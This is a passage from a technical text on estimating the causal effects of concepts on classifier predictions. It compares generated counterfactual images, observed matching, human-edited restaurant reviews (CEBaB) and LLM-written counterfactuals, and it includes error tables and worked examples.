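| Bars | 99%, 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Rooms | 60%, 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Rooms | 99%, 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Rooms | 95%, 5% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
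| Rooms | 99%, 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.94 |

The average error was 0.03 for the new pairs and 0.20 for the edited originals. For the rooms, the edited originals were less accurate than the plain difference, which involves no intervention. Their estimates were too low in all seven rows with a true effect above 0, perhaps because the hidden variables retained traces of the old concept value.

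This result is awkward for subgroup explanations because new pairs do not start from real images, so they cannot describe the members of a particular subgroup. Bjøru and colleagues also compare real photographs with edited ones, but they use a different type of generator.

TCAV only counts cases, so its scores need not equal the true effects, but they can mislead readers who take them as a measure of importance. In a further experiment with bars, the TCAV score was 1.0 even though the classifier made the same prediction whatever the colour.

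Editing original images worked much better for coloured digits, so the accuracy of this method can vary greatly with the kind of image. The true effects of colour ranged from 0.058 to 0.094 across seven datasets, and both ways of using the generator gave estimates within 0.005 of them. The plain difference was about 0.06 too high.

Goyal and colleagues did not know the true effects for CelebA, so they used StarGAN, the basis of Bjøru and colleagues' generator, to produce a reference estimate of how much blond hair affects a gender classifier. The estimate they got by editing original images was within about 0.01 of this reference. This is encouraging, but two generators trained on similar photographs may share faults.

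They also suggest a check that does not require knowing the true effects, which is to assign a meaningless concept to the images at random and estimate its effect. The estimate should be close to 0, and for the digits it was 0.003. A generator that fails this check is unreliable, but one that passes may still produce wrong estimates for real concepts.

### Using a real input instead of a generated one

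We can avoid generated inputs by using an observed match, which is a different real input that has the new concept value and otherwise resembles the original. For a review that praises a restaurant's lobster and decor but complains about a rude waiter, a match might praise another restaurant's pizza, atmosphere and service. The difference between the classifier's scores for the two reviews is the estimated effect of better service.

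If m(x) is the match for x, the corresponding estimate for a subgroup is

P(prediction would be ŷ′ | z_s, ŷ) ≈ (1/n) × Σ over x in D* of I[h(m(x)) = ŷ′]

One can also find several matches for each input and use the share of them that the classifier predicts to be ŷ′. As in the adjustment formula, each match should agree with the original input on common causes but may differ from it on downstream concepts.

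Matches are often inexact. Suppose a classifier's score for "old" rises by 0.02 with each year of age, and gray hair adds 0.10. We match three people without gray hair to the gray-haired people closest to them in age.

| Age | Score | Age of match | Score of match | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.35 | 46 | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 0.55 | 53 | 0.71 | 0.16 |
| 60 | 0.75 | 60 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

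The average difference is 0.16, but the true effect is 0.10 for everyone. The error does not cancel out because gray-haired people tend to be older, so the closest match is usually too old. The error can also affect labels. With a threshold of 0.5, the 40-year-old's match is labelled "old", but the 40-year-old with gray hair would score 0.45 and still be labelled "young".

To correct for the age gap, the economists Alberto Abadie and Guido Imbens proposed fitting a model that predicts gray-haired people's scores from their age, then subtracting the part of each difference that the gap accounts for (explained in *A First Course in Causal Inference*, 2023). For the 40-year-old, that part is 6 × 0.02 = 0.12, which leaves the correct 0.10. The accuracy of the correction depends on the accuracy of the model. Reusing matches also helps, according to *Matching Estimators for Causal Effects of Multiple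 Treatments* (2018), because each person then has more possible matches.

The bias becomes harder to avoid as we match on more attributes, because a person who is close in age may differ in income, weight or height. To halve the typical distance to the nearest match, we need twice as many people if we match on one attribute, but 2⁸ = 256 times as many if we match on eight.

*Multiply robust matching estimators of average and quantile treatment effects* (2020) restates Abadie and Imbens's result that the expected bias with n cases and d continuous attributes is of the order n^(−2/d). Random error shrinks as n^(−1/2). With 10,000 cases, and ignoring constants that depend on the data, the random error is about 0.01, while the bias is about 0.0001 for two attributes, 0.01 for four and 0.1 for eight. With four or more attributes, collecting more data does not make the bias negligible compared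 with the random error.

*On the consistency of bootstrap for matching estimators* (2024) is stricter and treats the bias as a problem when there is more than one attribute, probably because the bias in any one dataset can shrink more slowly than its average over many possible datasets.

With yes-or-no concepts, an exact match is possible, but the dataset may not contain one. Only 0.1% of the young women in CelebA have gray hair, so a test set of 2,000 photographs probably contains about one such woman. She would have to be the match for most of the 986 women in the gray-hair subgroup. Even the full dataset of about 200,000 photographs would provide only about a hundred such women.

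### A match does not share the original's prediction

Even an exact match on every concept can give the wrong answer for a subgroup defined by a prediction. Suppose skin is not in the vocabulary, and that 50% of people have smooth skin, 30% slightly lined skin and 20% deeply lined skin, whether or not their hair is gray. The classifier labels people without gray hair old only if their skin is deeply lined, but it labels people with gray hair old if their skin is at least slightly lined.

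The subgroup is the 80 people whom the classifier labels young. Gray hair would change the label to old for the 30 with slight lines, so the probability of sufficiency is 30/80 = 0.375. The matches are gray-haired people with the usual mix of skin, and the classifier labels half of them old, so the matching estimate is 0.50. This is too high because some of the matches have deeply lined skin, which nobody in the subgroup has.

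The matches show how often people without gray hair would be labelled old if their hair were gray, regardless of their present label. They give the right average effect for all 100 people, 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30. Monotonicity holds in this example, so the earlier formula recovers 0.30/0.80 = 0.375. Matching can therefore replace the generator for a subgroup, but only if we assume monotonicity.

### Restaurant reviews edited by people

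*CEBaB* provides known effects for texts. Paid workers rewrote 2,299 real restaurant reviews to change what they conveyed about the food, service, ambiance or noise while keeping the rest the same, which brought the total to 15,089 texts. Each aspect can be positive, negative or absent. Five workers checked the aspects of each text, and five gave it an overall rating of one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, most checkers agreed that the text conveyed the intended change.

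The classifiers predict the number of stars. The reference effect is a classifier's output for the edited review minus its output for the original. This can differ from the concept's effect on human readers. Changing the service from bad to good raised the workers' ratings by 0.98 stars on average, but it raised the predictions of BERT, a widely used language network, by 1.42, so a faithful explanation of BERT should give 1.42.

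To score the methods on individual reviews, *CEBaB* treats each effect as a list of five changes, one in the probability of each star rating. It compares the estimated effect with the reference by overall distance, difference in size, and difference in direction. For an observed match, the output for the original review cancels out, so the overall distance is the distance between the classifier's outputs for the match and for the edited review.

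Some of the results for BERT are below. Lower values are better, and a direction error of 1 means the estimated direction is unrelated to the true one.

| Method | Overall | Size | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.94 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Observed match | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Plain difference | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Regression on the concepts | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Removing the concept inside the network | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
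| TCAV | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

The match was a randomly chosen review with the same predicted aspects as the edited one. This simple method estimated the size of the effects best and came close to the best result for direction. But its overall error was hardly lower than TCAV's, and TCAV got the direction no better than chance. A single match adds a lot of noise because two reviews can agree on all four aspects and still differ in many other ways.

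The references are imprecise too. In 176 cases, two workers independently made the same change to the same review, and the ratings of the two resulting texts usually differed by no more than one star. A one-star difference is about as large as the average effect of better service, which is 0.98.

### Counterfactuals written by a language model

In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) used the same reviews to compare matches with counterfactuals written by language models. They explained five classifiers and averaged the errors over 24 kinds of change and all three measures.

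ChatGPT, given three examples of the task, had an error of 0.30, and a much smaller model trained on human edits had an error of 0.28. Picking a random review with the new concept value gave an error of 0.66. Also matching the review on the predicted values of the other three aspects reduced the error only to 0.58.

Gat and colleagues also trained a network to find better matches. It learned to place each review close to its counterfactuals, which ChatGPT wrote during training, and far from reviews in which the wrong aspect had changed. This reduced the error to 0.52, and averaging over ten matches reduced it to 0.46. Once trained, the network does not need a language model to write counterfactuals, and Gat and colleagues report that matching can be up to 1,000 times faster.

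The main limitation was that the candidates usually included no good match. There were only about 730 of them for 81 possible combinations of aspects, or about nine per combination. When Gat and colleagues added the human-edited reviews to the candidates, the same network's error fell to 0.09, so it could select a good match when one was available.

### References from a structural causal model

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (January 2026) objected in *LIBERTy* that a human edit is only a guess at what the text would have been if a concept had been different. They built a benchmark that derives its counterfactuals from a fully specified causal model. It covers interviews with nurses about workplace violence, medical forum posts, and personal statements by job applicants.

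For each text, the causal model generates the concept values from equations and random noise. The language model GPT-4o then writes the text from these values, a template and a few invented facts about the author. To produce the counterfactual, Toker and colleagues keep the noise, the template and the invented facts, change one concept, recalculate the concepts that depend on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again. They turn off the randomness in GPT-4o's choice of words. This procedure follows Pearl's three steps, except that abduction, which means inferring the noise, is trivial because the noise was recorded.

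One equation sets each nurse's level of experience (0, 1 or 2) to 0.8 × age group + noise, rounded to the nearest level. A nurse in age group 1 with a noise value of 0.3 gets 1.1, which rounds to 1. In age group 2, the same nurse would get 1.9, which rounds to 2. A second nurse with a noise value of −0.2 would get 0.6 in age group 1 and 1.4 in age group 2, which both round to 1. The two nurses could have identical interviews, even though moving from age group 1 to 2 would raise only the first nurse's experience level.

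No method that uses only the text can be right about both nurses, so some error on this benchmark is unavoidable when a concept has downstream concepts. Toker and colleagues nevertheless describe an error of 0 as perfect.

Toker and colleagues found nearly the reverse of Gat and colleagues' ranking of the methods. Both columns show the average of the same three measures, but the texts and classifiers differ, so only the order of the methods is comparable. Gat and colleagues' figures are for ten matches or generated texts per review, and Toker and colleagues' are for three matches per text.

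| Method | Restaurant reviews | LIBERTy |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals written by a language model | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Match on predicted concepts | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Match by a general-purpose sentence network | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Match by a network trained to predict the label | 0.53 | 0.34 |

Toker and colleagues argue that the reversal occurs because people and language models both change as little of a text as possible when editing, so a benchmark based on human edits rewards imitation of human editing. This is plausible, but their own benchmark may favour matches in a similar way, because GPT-4o wrote both the candidates and the references, while Gemini wrote the competing counterfactuals without knowing the causal model's equations.

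Changing the instructions to Gemini made only a small difference. In a trial with the job applications, the error was 0.57 when Gemini could change downstream concepts, as in the main results, and 0.54 when it was told to keep all other concepts fixed. Gemini's guesses about the downstream concepts apparently did not help. The best matches had a much lower error for job applications than either version, at 0.35.

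The success of the network trained to predict the label is harder to interpret. On the restaurant reviews, such a network did about as well as random matching. On LIBERTy it came first, but its error ranged from 0.16 for a DeBERTa classifier to 0.48 for GPT-4o. The low error for DeBERTa may partly reflect the similarity between the classifier and the network that chose the matches, since both were DeBERTa networks trained to predict the label.

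Which benchmark is more relevant to face classifiers depends on the concept. Gray hair has no downstream concepts, so a question about it resembles an edit that changes only what a review conveys about the service. A question about age or makeup resembles *LIBERTy*, where other concepts have to change as well. Neither benchmark tests photographs, and the only pictures with known true effects in these studies are artificial.

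### Subgroups that share a prediction

None of these benchmarks scores effects in subgroups that share a prediction. Goyal and colleagues mention that one could average their individual estimates over a chosen set, such as the images a classifier gets wrong, but they report averages over the whole test set. *CEBaB* scores individual effects and explicitly does not test average effects. Toker and colleagues test whether methods rank concepts correctly across a whole dataset, which does not show whether any estimate for a subgroup is accurate.

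Accuracy for individuals is a poor guide to accuracy for a subgroup. Suppose a change would switch the predictions for 30 of 100 inputs. One method misses 10 of these switches and wrongly reports 10 others, so it makes 20 mistakes but correctly estimates the probability of a switch as 0.30. Another method finds all 30 switches but wrongly reports 10 others, so it makes only 10 mistakes but estimates the probability as 0.40. The second method would score higher on a benchmark of individual effects.

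The best matching method on LIBERTy could also do badly for such subgroups. A network trained to predict the label tends to place texts with the same label close together. The nearest text with the new concept value may therefore often have the old prediction, which would make the estimated probability of sufficiency too low.

The existing data would allow a direct test, because *CEBaB* contains 851 pairs of reviews that differ only in whether the service is good or bad. One could take the bad-service reviews that a classifier gives two stars, calculate the share whose good-service counterparts get at least three, and compare this share with each method's estimate.
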